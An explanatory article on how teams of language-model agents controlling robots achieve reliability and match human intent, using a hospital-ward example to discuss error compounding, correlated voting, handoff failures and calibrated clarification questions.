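# Reliability and Human Intent in Teams of Language-Model Agents Working with People

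## Agent teams and the people they work with

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses actions and receives the results. An action may be a message to a person, a search in a database or a command to a robot. An agent team is two or more such agents that share a task and exchange messages, whether or not each has its own robot. Researchers and companies have been connecting these agents to robots since about 2022. In the resulting systems, the people nearby make the requests, supply what the agents lack and step in when something goes wrong.

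Three agents work in a hypothetical hospital ward. A scheduling agent, which has no body, reads the ward's records and assigns jobs. One robot delivers trays along the corridors, and another, in the ward kitchen, has an arm that can fill a cup and set it on a tray. At three in the afternoon, a nurse tells them, "bring the lady in room 12 her usual". The nurse doesn't say who the lady is, what she usually has, which machine should do what, or who should hand her the cup.

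### How an agent moves a robot

An agent runs in a loop. Software gives the model the request, a description of the situation and a list of available actions. If the description includes camera pictures, the model has to be a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model outputs one of the actions, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the job ends or the agent asks for help. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, that most agents also have a memory and some means of planning.

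For a robot, the actions on the list are usually skills, which are ready-made actions, such as "go to" or "pick up", that an agent can call by name. The agent supplies the name and the details ("go to", "room 12"), and the skill controls the wheel speeds and joint angles. Lakhnati, Pascher and Gerken (2023), in *Exploring a GPT-based Large Language Model for Variable Autonomy*, first gave OpenAI's GPT a fixed vocabulary of robot instructions but found that it did not keep to it. So they switched to function calling, an OpenAI feature in which the model fills in a structured command that ordinary software can execute.

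A skill can itself be a neural network. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a short instruction directly into movement, and an agent can call one like any other skill. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 does this with movement models and navigation software that developers register as its tools (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). In a demonstration, it fetches a snack by calling the navigation and arm functions of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot.

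The main reason for this division of labour is speed. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports that keeping a legged robot upright in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The language models tested produced one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without extended reasoning. Even when the researchers paused the simulation between commands to remove the effect of delay, no model got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. Models that steered a simulated robot arm move by move finished at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks. Results were much better when the models could call on pretrained movement software. However, a language model supervising a vision-language-action model did somewhat worse overall than the vision-language-action model alone, although the strongest supervisors helped with tasks that it could not manage by itself.

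By late 2026 the case for limiting language models to high-level planning had weakened. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) recalls the common view that these models plan well but are too slow and too poor at spatial reasoning for full control, and argues that newer models are eroding that view. In September he still rated them well below dedicated robot software. Two months later, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) put general language models first and second in the company's index of robot-control systems. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports a simulation in which models practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only their notes and code, and then faced new rooms. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but only five dishes reached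 the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry reached the washing machine.

A poor list of skills can hold a good model back. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. The model succeeded 25% of the time when it chose among predefined motions from their text descriptions. When it steered from the camera images, it reached 90% on a harder test, at about $5 an attempt. This is one vendor's experiment with one robot, which is too little evidence for abandoning skills. In the RoboColiseum simulation benchmark, four leading models trailed a specialised one at general manipulation but beat specialised models at following instructions, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. A well-made skill includes practical knowledge that a general model may lack. In one of the benchmark's tests, the model recognised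 a pot but gripped it badly until the prompt told it to hold the handles.

All of these tests used one robot at a time, so they give evidence about what each team member can do, but not about how well the members work together.

### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, one central agent plans for every robot. On the ward, the scheduling agent would write the whole sequence (fill the cup, load the tray, drive to room 12) and the two robots would only execute skills. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 can work this way, splitting a long chore among several robots. A central planner with information about the whole task can plan for all the robots at once, but it becomes a bottleneck as the group grows, and everything stops if it fails. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (Li, An and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness in central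 control generally. A lone planner directing several robots is not an agent team, because it has no other agent to exchange messages with, so its success rate is little evidence of how well agents that have to negotiate would perform.

Giving each robot its own agent removes the single point of failure. The delivery robot's agent could report a blocked corridor and agree on a new pick-up time directly with the kitchen robot's agent. But the conversation gets longer with every member, and each agent has to read it. Li and colleagues cite experiments by Chen and colleagues in a simulated grid, where fully decentralised discussion broke down with more than a few agents because the message history filled the space the model had for input.

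In the third arrangement, a lead agent takes the request and passes parts of it to specialised assistants. One might search the records, another check the plan and a third talk to staff. The lead then combines their results. A robot's agent can be one of the assistants, which lets it object to a plan the robot cannot carry out.

Chen and colleagues compared a central planner, a decentralised group and two hybrids on simulated warehouse tasks. With six agents or fewer, the central planner and the better hybrid did about equally well, though the central planner needed more steps. The decentralised group and the other hybrid did clearly worse. On more complex tasks, the better hybrid did better than the central planner. Newer models can read far more text at once than those tested, so the point at which discussion stops working has probably moved. The trade-off remains, because every message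 still takes time to write and read.

### What the people do

The nurse first makes a request. A minute later she may be answering a question, if the scheduling agent finds two plausible meanings and asks which one she intends. A question that the team asks a person before acting is a clarification. Someone else may be supervising, perhaps a ward manager with a screen that shows where the robots are. When a person corrects the team's work or takes it over, that is an intervention. A porter might do a delegated subtask, such as opening a door that the robot cannot open. Patients and visitors in the corridor have asked for nothing, but the robots must still avoid hitting them.

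Zou and colleagues divide people's contributions along similar lines: supplying information, giving feedback and taking control. They use "delegation" to mean a person assigning work to an agent. On the ward, agents also assign work to people, which changes what the team needs to know because a porter can be busy or can refuse. Their survey also separates "lazy" users, who say little more than whether the agent was right or wrong, from "informative" ones, who explain and demonstrate. A nurse in the middle of a shift will often have time only for the first kind of feedback.

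People's habits also affect how they talk to agents. Lakhnati and colleagues had 12 participants talk to three simulated robots in virtual reality, each with its own GPT-4 agent. Most participants had fixed ideas about how to speak to a robot and seldom tested what the agents could understand. The few who did had more natural conversations. A simulation with 12 people is weak evidence, but it gives designers a reason to expect short commands even when a team could understand more.

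Safety-critical industries have written down what they expect of such partnerships. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers, and sorts them by whether people lead, robots lead or the two share the duty. The requirements cover status updates, allocation of control, decision support, safety, performance monitoring and the human's final authority. A system may also have to notice that its operator is tired. The taxonomy fitted 412 of 448 further requirements from other sources, so it seems to capture most of what engineers ask for.

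Bystanders appear in these requirements mainly as people to keep safe. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that Google also tests whether the model asks for human help when it is uncertain.

### Reliability and intent alignment

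Whether the nurse gets what she asked for depends on the team's reliability and its intent alignment, and a team can have either without the other. Reliability is how consistently a team completes a task as planned, over repeated runs and changed conditions. Intent alignment is how closely what the team tries to do matches what the people it serves want.

Suppose the lady in room 12 is Mrs Hale, who has diabetes. She moved in from another ward at noon, after the previous patient had gone home. The nurse knows her from earlier stays, and her care notes list her usual, black tea without sugar. The kitchen's delivery log for room 12 shows the previous patient's order, milky tea with two sugars every afternoon.

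In one run, the scheduling agent looks up Mrs Hale's notes and plans for black tea, and the kitchen robot fills the cup. The delivery robot then reaches a fire door that someone has closed. It cannot open doors, so it waits there until the tea is cold. The same thing happens on the next two days. The team understood exactly what the nurse meant, but its reliability is zero. Although it fails consistently, only completed tasks count towards reliability.

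Now suppose the door is open, and the scheduling agent searches the delivery log by room number and finds the milky tea. The kitchen robot makes it, the delivery robot brings it four minutes later, and every agent reports success. Ten repetitions would give ten identical cups, so the team is perfectly reliable, but Mrs Hale gets the wrong tea, with two sugars in it. The robots' own records would show no fault.

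In a run where the team gets both right, the scheduling agent compares the log with the admissions list and finds that the patient has changed. It asks the nurse whether she means Mrs Hale's black tea without sugar, and she says yes. It checks the route, sees the closed door and asks a porter to open it. The tea arrives hot, and the porter sets it within Mrs Hale's reach.

The arithmetic is simple:

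P(the nurse gets what she wanted) = P(right goal) × P(completion, given the right goal)

Suppose the team picks the right goal in 80 of 100 requests and completes half of its attempts. Then 40 patients get the right drink and 10 get a wrong one. If better robots raise completion to 90%, 72 patients get the right drink and 18 get a wrong one. Greater reliability helps most patients here, but it also means the team completes more of the requests it misunderstood. On a ward, bringing a patient the wrong drink may be worse than a robot getting stuck at a door and bringing nothing.

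Most published success rates for robots measure only the second factor, because the tester fixes the goal beforehand. Artificial Analysis, for instance, told the models which melody to play on a toy piano, so they did not have to interpret an unclear request, such as a nurse asking for "her usual".

### Alignment as shared understanding

Some roboticists use the word "alignment" more broadly. Dana Kulić of Monash University and her colleagues argue in "Human-robot teams depend on alignment" (*Nature Electronics*, 2026) that good teams need a shared, current understanding of what each teammate can and cannot do, the task and the situation, and everyone's roles and timing. CSIRO (2026), Australia's national science agency, where some of them work, summarises the argument. On this account, a capable person and a capable robot can still make a poor team if either is wrong about what the other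 can do or whose turn it is to act.

The account goes beyond intent alignment by requiring people and agents to understand each other. The scheduling agent should know what the nurse wants, the nurse should know that the delivery robot cannot open doors, and the porter should know that the robot is waiting for him. The first run failed partly because nobody on the ward knew this about the robot, even though the team's goal was correct. The word "current" matters just as much, because milky tea was right for room 12 until that morning.

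Research on human teams supports the general idea. Researchers call a team's common expectations about tasks, roles and procedures *shared mental models*. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) gives the example of medical trauma teams, whose specialists use these models to coordinate quickly and still adapt when a case breaks the routine. Kulić and colleagues warn that more communication from robots can add workload and distraction, and that what matters is getting the right information to the right teammate in time. They also say that more work is needed on how to measure alignment and how much of it a given task needs. The account therefore gives designers a good list of things to check, but no way yet to score alignment.

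### From SayCan to late 2026

In 2022, Google's SayCan multiplied a language model's score for how useful each of a robot's skills would be for the request by a learned estimate of how likely the robot was to succeed with that skill from its current position. The robot then used the skill with the highest product. RoCo (2023) gave each robot arm its own agent and let the agents talk through a joint plan. Li and colleagues report that its main obstacle on real robots was a vision system that misidentified objects, so the agents' discussion relied on a partly wrong description of the scene. SMART-LLM, also from 2023, planned centrally, with a language model that broke an instruction into subtasks and assigned them to robots according to their skills. These systems introduced designs that are still in use, but they ran on models that are now several generations old, so their failure rates are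 weak evidence of how often current systems fail.

The factory pilots of late 2026 are simpler than the ward. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid picks metal brackets from bulk bins and sorts them into containers in production-line order. One Gemini model tracks the workflow and another moves the arms and hands, so this is a single agent with a very capable skill. 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that the robot succeeded 96% of the time, but the pilot is a proof of concept and the companies have not disclosed the number of trials or how long the task took. Teams of different kinds of robots are at an earlier stage. Google has shown Apollo 2 working with a two-armed Franka robot, but its announcement gives no success rate for the pair. In some shops and cafés, agents manage human staff without using robots.

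## How errors add up in a team

Bringing Mrs Hale her tea takes about ten steps. The scheduling agent reads the request, finds the patient, looks up her drink and assigns the work. The kitchen robot finds a cup, fills it and sets it on the tray. The delivery robot picks up the tray, drives to room 12 and presents the cup. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, and a failure at one step has no bearing on the others, the probabilities multiply:

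0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Suppose a team of agents does a job in ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each step fails independently of the others. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the team completes the job about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 90%. For the team to complete the job 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

The multiplication assumes that steps fail independently, but often they don't. If each step still succeeds 95% of the time, the job's success rate could be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps ever fail in the same run, to 95%, if all the failures fall in the same runs. A ward whose wireless network drops out one afternoon in twenty would be close to 95%, because the steps would fail together.

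The calculation also leaves out repair, whose value depends mostly on noticing failures. Suppose the team retries each failure it notices once, again with a 95% chance of success. The whole job then succeeds about 97.5% of the time if the team notices every failure, and about 77% of the time if it notices only half.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Mrs Hale wants her tea every afternoon, so a single success is weak evidence of how reliably she will get it. Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines pass@k as the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k as the probability that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 80% of the time, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%.

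The first measure suits work where someone can test the results and throw away the failures, as programmers do with code. A hospital ward should use pass^k, because one correct drink doesn't make up for giving a patient four wrong ones.

The two can differ widely. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, with 20 runs of each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of single runs and had a pass^20 of 46.89%. If every run had been an independent draw at 58.31%, twenty successes in a row would have happened about once in 50,000 tries. The real figure is much higher because the model nearly always solves some tasks and seldom solves others. A ward manager can therefore find out which jobs the team always completes and give it only those.

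Other models are less consistent across repeated attempts. *Bank-World* (2026) reports eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, Gemini completed 19 tasks at least once and none all eight times, while Opus completed 17 at least once and six every time. These counts predict future runs only if conditions stay the same, and on a ward they rarely do. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) comes closer to ward conditions because its ten runs of each type of office task all used different details. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 78.7% of runs but completed all ten versions of only 40.6% of the task types.

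Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of a set of web research and customer service tasks. To score consistency, they took each task's success rate p, computed (2p − 1)² and averaged the results over the tasks. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always or never succeeds scores 1. An agent that fails every task every time therefore gets a perfect consistency score, so the score means little without the success rate.

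The models often failed at tasks they had already solved, and their overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases. Most models handled faulty tools well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. This would be a problem on a hospital ward, where each nurse phrases requests in her own way. The newest models in the study date from mid-2026. GPT-6 Astra's modest drop between one run and twenty suggests that the strongest models have since become more consistent, although the benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison. All of these figures come from single agents working with text and software.

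### What a vote buys

Engineers usually deal with weak parts by adding redundancy. The ward could ask three agents about Mrs Hale's drink and let the majority decide. If each agent is right 80% of the time and they err independently, all three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³) and exactly two are right in 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right in 89.6%. More generally, if each agent's accuracy is p, the majority's accuracy is p²(3 − 2p).

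Now suppose that in half of all cases the three agents rely on the same evidence, such as the delivery log for room 12, and so give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. In those cases the vote adds nothing:

½ × 80% + ½ × 89.6% = 84.8%

Although coinciding failures make a chain of steps more reliable, they make a vote less reliable, and here they remove half the gain from voting. Adding voters can't fully make up for this loss. Five independent voters would be right 94.2% of the time, and a large enough crowd would almost never be wrong. But when all the voters are wrong together in one case out of ten, no crowd can be right more than 90% of the time.

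*Odds Law* (2026) contains a proof of the general rule. Voting hits a floor of this kind when some situations make the whole group more likely to be wrong than right. If the shared influences only add noise, a larger group still arrives at the truth, but more slowly. A common shorthand converts n correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the voters' errors, from 0 for independent voters to 1 for identical ones. At ρ = 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the same formula to the final votes of agent teams. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading calls by language models, ρ was 0.96, which made three voters equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often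 as one of them alone. Three independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have had a correct majority 64.9% of the time.

A cautious ward might require all three agents to approve a drink before any robot moves. Suppose there are only two candidate drinks and each agent chooses the wrong one 20% of the time. Independent agents would all approve the wrong drink in 0.8% of cases (0.2³). If a common source determines all three answers in half the cases, they would do so in 10.4%, thirteen times as often. A unanimous vote is therefore much weaker evidence when the agents share a source.

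The number of approvals to require depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models on yes-or-no screening tasks. Setting the threshold according to the seriousness of each kind of error and the correlation between errors cut losses by about 16% compared with a simple majority. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system in which several specialised critics can each veto a result, and reports that it intercepted over 90% of errors before users saw them. That figure comes from the company that built the system, and the approach depends on the critics missing different errors.

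### Why copies of one model err together

Copies of a model have the same parameters, learned from the same training data, so a question that misleads one copy will usually mislead the others. Models choose their words with some randomness, but this often changes the phrasing without correcting the mistake.

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), for example, researchers had models predict how individual people would vote, running each prediction five times. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of people, and five runs were no better than one for the groups it represented worst. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, tested whether giving each copy a different way of approaching the problem would help, and it did not help. In the paper's illustration, a correlation of 0.3 between attempts reduces eight attempts to the equivalent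 of 2.6 independent votes.

Mixing models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. If more accurate models still share more errors, mixing models may help teams less as models improve.

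A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but counting votes did not reveal which one.

These studies used text. The closest evidence for robots is *Hidden Clones* (2026), which examines voting among vision-language models when most of the voters come from one family of related models. A large family whose members make nearly the same errors contributes about one independent vote. *Hidden Clones* proposes having each family settle on an answer first, then giving each family one vote. This helps when the families differ in size and each is right more often than wrong.

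For the ward, giving the agents different sources of evidence would probably help more than using different models. One agent could read the delivery log and another the admissions list, so that a change of patient shows up as a disagreement between them. Voting still can't recover a fact that none of the agents received.

### Where teams go wrong

The arithmetic treats agents as parts that either work or fail. Agents that talk to each other can also fail through the conversation. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected over 1,600 traces, which are step-by-step records of a team's work, from seven software frameworks for agent teams. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. The researchers identified 14 ways of failing and put them in three groups:

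- **System design**: for example, an agent repeats steps that it has already finished.
- **Misalignment between agents**: for example, an agent ignores a colleague's input or fails to ask about something unclear. This is a separate matter from intent alignment.
- **Verification**: for example, a checker approves faulty work.

The models were from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, so the failure rates are out of date. The categories have remained more useful, and later researchers have used them to study which failures matter most. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), repeated steps appeared in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs, but also in 59% of its successful ones. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of the failed runs and only 14% of the successful ones. A common fault may do little harm, and a list of faults from failed runs alone can't show which faults are harmful.

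Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for debates in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. In most of their tests, agents first answered alone, then read each other's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those went past the first round. Agents failed to repair an error in 94.9% of these 3,211 attempts and had failures in reaching agreement in 83.4%.

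The first of these percentages partly results from how the sample was chosen, because a debate that runs for several rounds and still ends wrong has, almost by definition, left some error uncorrected. The 500 successful debates that the researchers examined are more informative, because 91.2% of them also contained an error. Faulty reasoning appeared in 35% of each group. But agents settled on an answer too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones, and a misreading of the question persisted in 60% and 8%, respectively. These gaps are large, though smaller ones would mean little because the researchers labelled the two groups with different prompts.

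Debate still did more good than harm. Majorities that began right stayed right about nine times in ten, and those that began wrong corrected themselves about a third of the time. A correct minority lost the argument in 13.5% of debates and won it in 5.8%. The agents also grew more confident when they were wrong, so a team can't safely settle a dispute by trusting the most confident agent.

The tasks were text-based and the models were open-weight, with at most about 120 billion parameters, so the exact rates probably won't hold for stronger models or for robots. The broader finding, that successful teams also make mistakes but repair more of them, fits the retry calculation and seems likely to hold for them too.

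### Errors at handoffs

Many errors arise when one agent passes work to another. *AgentAsk* (2025) annotated 824 cases and found four kinds of faulty handoff, shown here with examples from the ward.

| Kind of error | Share | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted content | 36.8% | "Black tea" becomes "milky tea" in a summary |
| Missing content | 29.1% | The message leaves out "no sugar" |
| Unclear reference | 27.3% | "Her usual" could mean either patient's drink |
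| Wrong recipient for the job | 6.8% | The delivery robot gets the job of opening a fire door |

Summaries are especially risky for prohibitions. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests whether an instruction to stop still holds after it passes between agents. It held in all 120 cases when the next agent received it directly, but in 65.8% when the message put a deadline ahead of it or left the outstanding approval for someone later to resolve. For example, a summary can turn "Do not serve before the nurse confirms" into a note that confirmation is pending, which the next agent may treat as a minor detail.

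The receiving agent often doesn't check for the problem. In one forecasting case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an early stage supplied thin evidence and the later stages turned it into a confident estimate without checking it. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) note that a small mistake can spread through later rounds in this way until it is hard to tell which agent made it.

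People also have trouble handing over work. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) describes handovers as among the most frequent points of critical error in high-stakes work. The information the next worker needs is often partly in the records and partly in the departing worker's memory, and the two can conflict. A robot team that takes over at the end of a shift has the same problem.

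### When more agents help

Each extra agent adds another check on the work and at least one more handoff. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured this tradeoff in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working separately, agents debating as equals, agents under a central coordinator, and a hybrid of the last two. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so a team could not do better merely by using more computation.

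| Task | One agent | Best team | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Central coordinator |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | Debate |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | Debate |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | Separate agents |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | Hybrid |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Hybrid |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news, and the coordinator combines what they find. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because it is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. The teams split it into jobs such as looking up the recipe and checking the inventory, which a single agent did along the way, and they used much of their budget on messages. Success fell to 17% in the worst arrangement, in which agents worked separately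 and their answers were never compared. Those agents did not vote, so their poor results are not evidence against voting.

Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that adding agents rarely helps once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is useful only as a rule of thumb. The office tasks are an exception, and the statistical link between single-agent success and the effect of adding agents weakened when the researchers allowed for having only six benchmarks. If the rule holds, the case for using teams weakens as models improve, and the models in this study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are already behind current ones.

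The paper's figures for error "amplification", 17.2 times among separate agents and 4.4 times under a coordinator, are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The teams' rate of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

As teams grew, the number of turns increased faster than the number of agents. With a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four had little left for its own reasoning. In tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped improving at a smaller team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several other studies in which the gains from adding agents levelled off or reversed.

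Pitre and colleagues found that going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became rarer, but larger groups more often overruled a minority that had the right answer. Giving the agents access to relevant documents cut failures on two sets of research questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. A ward would probably gain more from connecting its agents to the admissions list than from adding a fourth agent.

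### From text to robots

An early test on a real robot also found no simple benefit from adding agents. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Rosser and Carmichael (2024) used GPT-4 agents to write code for a Spot robot. They compared a coder alone, a coder with a reviewer, and a coder with a reviewer and a planner. Each set-up had three attempts at seven requests, which ranged from "Take me to the nearest chair" to a cry for help after a snake bite.

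Overall performance did not differ significantly between set-ups, and there was no trend with the number of agents. The coder and reviewer made the fewest coding errors. Their error rate was 9 percentage points below the lone coder's and 14 below the largest team's, which amounts to two and three attempts out of the 21 per set-up. The study is useful as history, but it is too small and too old to settle how large a robot team should be today.

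Kim, Gu and colleagues list robots among the settings they have not tested. The multiplication and voting formulas apply to robots unchanged if someone measures the failure rates and correlations on the robots. Robots' agents that use the same model should still share errors, though cameras in different places may give them more independent evidence than several readings of one document. Repair is harder to predict, because a sensor can detect an empty gripper without any debate among agents, but a robot can't undo a spilled cup of tea as easily as an agent can revise a paragraph.

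The results on team size concern the number of agents, which is separate from the number of robots a ward needs. The ward needs two robots because one has to stay in the kitchen while the other drives to room 12. One central planner can direct both, so a second planning agent is worth adding only if it catches errors or saves time.

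## Working out what people want

The nurse's request to "bring the lady in room 12 her usual" leaves out most of what the team needs to know. "Her usual" could mean Mrs Hale's black tea or the previous patient's milky tea. The nurse doesn't mention the most important limit, no sugar. She may want the tea at once, or only after a blood test. And if Mrs Hale would like two sugars, the team can't tell from the request whose wishes to follow.

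People make indirect requests because they usually work. In *Enhancing Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues had 36 people assemble, sort and polish objects with a robot. The robot acted on indirect requests, such as "and the last one", for one group but obeyed only direct commands for the other. People in the first group rated the teamwork as more fluent, the goals as better aligned and the robot as more trustworthy. They often made indirect requests without noticing, relying on earlier commands, gestures and the positions of objects. But experimenters were operating the robot, so the study measures how much people value being understood, not how often a language model would understand them. Participants worried that misreadings outside the laboratory would damage trust.

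### Deciding when to ask

A team can fill these gaps by asking questions, but a nurse who has to answer five of them to get a cup of tea might save no effort by delegating. The team therefore needs a rule for deciding when a request is clear enough to act on. A language model's own confidence is a poor basis for that rule because models are sometimes confident and wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that uses past cases to decide when a single robot should ask.

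The language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the five letters, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score. The method scores letters rather than whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

The next stage uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a chosen probability of containing the right one. Someone collects N past cases, known as the calibration set, and labels the right option in each. For every case, the software computes

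κ = 1 − (the model's score for the right option)

so κ is small when the model favoured the right option and large when it didn't. The software sorts these values from smallest to largest. If ε is the failure rate that the ward will tolerate, the cut-off q is the value at rank

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. In a new case, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

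Suppose the ward has 400 labelled requests and tolerates a 15% failure rate. Then (400 + 1) × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341, so q is the 341st smallest value. If that value is 0.80, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.20. For Mrs Hale, the model might give black tea 0.55, milky tea with sugar 0.30 and the other three options 0.15 between them. Only the two teas reach 0.20, so the robot asks the nurse which one she means.

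The guarantee comes from counting. If the new request is the same kind of case as the 400 old ones, its κ is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 places in the combined order. It falls within the first 341 with probability 341/401, or just over 85%, and whenever it does, the right option is among those the robot keeps. This holds even if the model is inaccurate. A worse model produces larger values of κ, so the robot keeps more options and asks more questions. In Ren and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, still met an 85% target but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

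KnowNo assigns a job with several steps the κ of its worst step. The 85% therefore applies to the complete plan and doesn't shrink as steps are added.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers the plan but not its execution, so a robot can still drop the cup. It also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly. In an office kitchen, KnowNo's mobile robot had the right plan in 87% of trials and finished the task in 76%. Without asking for help, it had the right plan in 62% and finished in 51%. A simpler method, which added options until the model's own probabilities reached a chosen total, also had the right plan in 87% of trials, but it asked for help in 81% of them, compared with 67% for KnowNo.

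The 85% also includes the requests that a person helped with. If a robot asks for help in 67% of cases and acts alone in 33%, all the failures could occur when it acts alone and the guarantee would still hold. In that worst case, 15 of every 33 unaided actions, or 45%, would be wrong. A ward should therefore measure errors separately for the drinks that the team delivers without asking.

The guarantee is an average over the calibration sets the ward might have collected, so an unlucky set of 400 can give a cut-off that lets too few options through. Ren and colleagues corrected for this by choosing a cut-off that lets more options through, so that one fixed set of 400 would reach the target with 99% probability. For an 85% target, their formula moves the cut-off from rank 341 to about rank 357. The guarantee is also an average over kinds of request. Suppose 90% of requests concern settled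 patients, and the right drink is among the options for 93% of those. The overall rate would still be 85% if the right drink were among the options for only 13% of requests about new arrivals like Mrs Hale.

New cases must also resemble the old ones. A cut-off based on labels from a quiet week in spring may not suit a winter with a new menu and agency nurses. One remedy is to keep adjusting the cut-off during use. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) describes a robot that recalibrates whenever an expert corrects it and asks for help when its uncertainty grows. The robot used policies learned from demonstrations, so it is unclear whether the method suits language-model planners. On a ward, the method would also depend on nurses correcting the team often enough to detect the change.

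Labelling 400 cases took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single steps and four hours for longer tasks, so a ward would have time to repeat it. The robot's questions are a greater burden. In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's partly hidden preferences. It had the right plan in 76% of trials, against a target of 75%, but asked at least one question in 92% of them.

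### Several robots, fewer questions

Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, extended calibrated asking to teams. In their system, S-ATLAS, each robot has its own language model. The robots choose actions in turn, each with a record of the choices already made. The worst decision by any robot at any step determines the value for a calibration case, so a single cut-off covers the whole team's plan. A robot left with more than one option can first have the team choose again in a different order. If that doesn't help, it asks a person.

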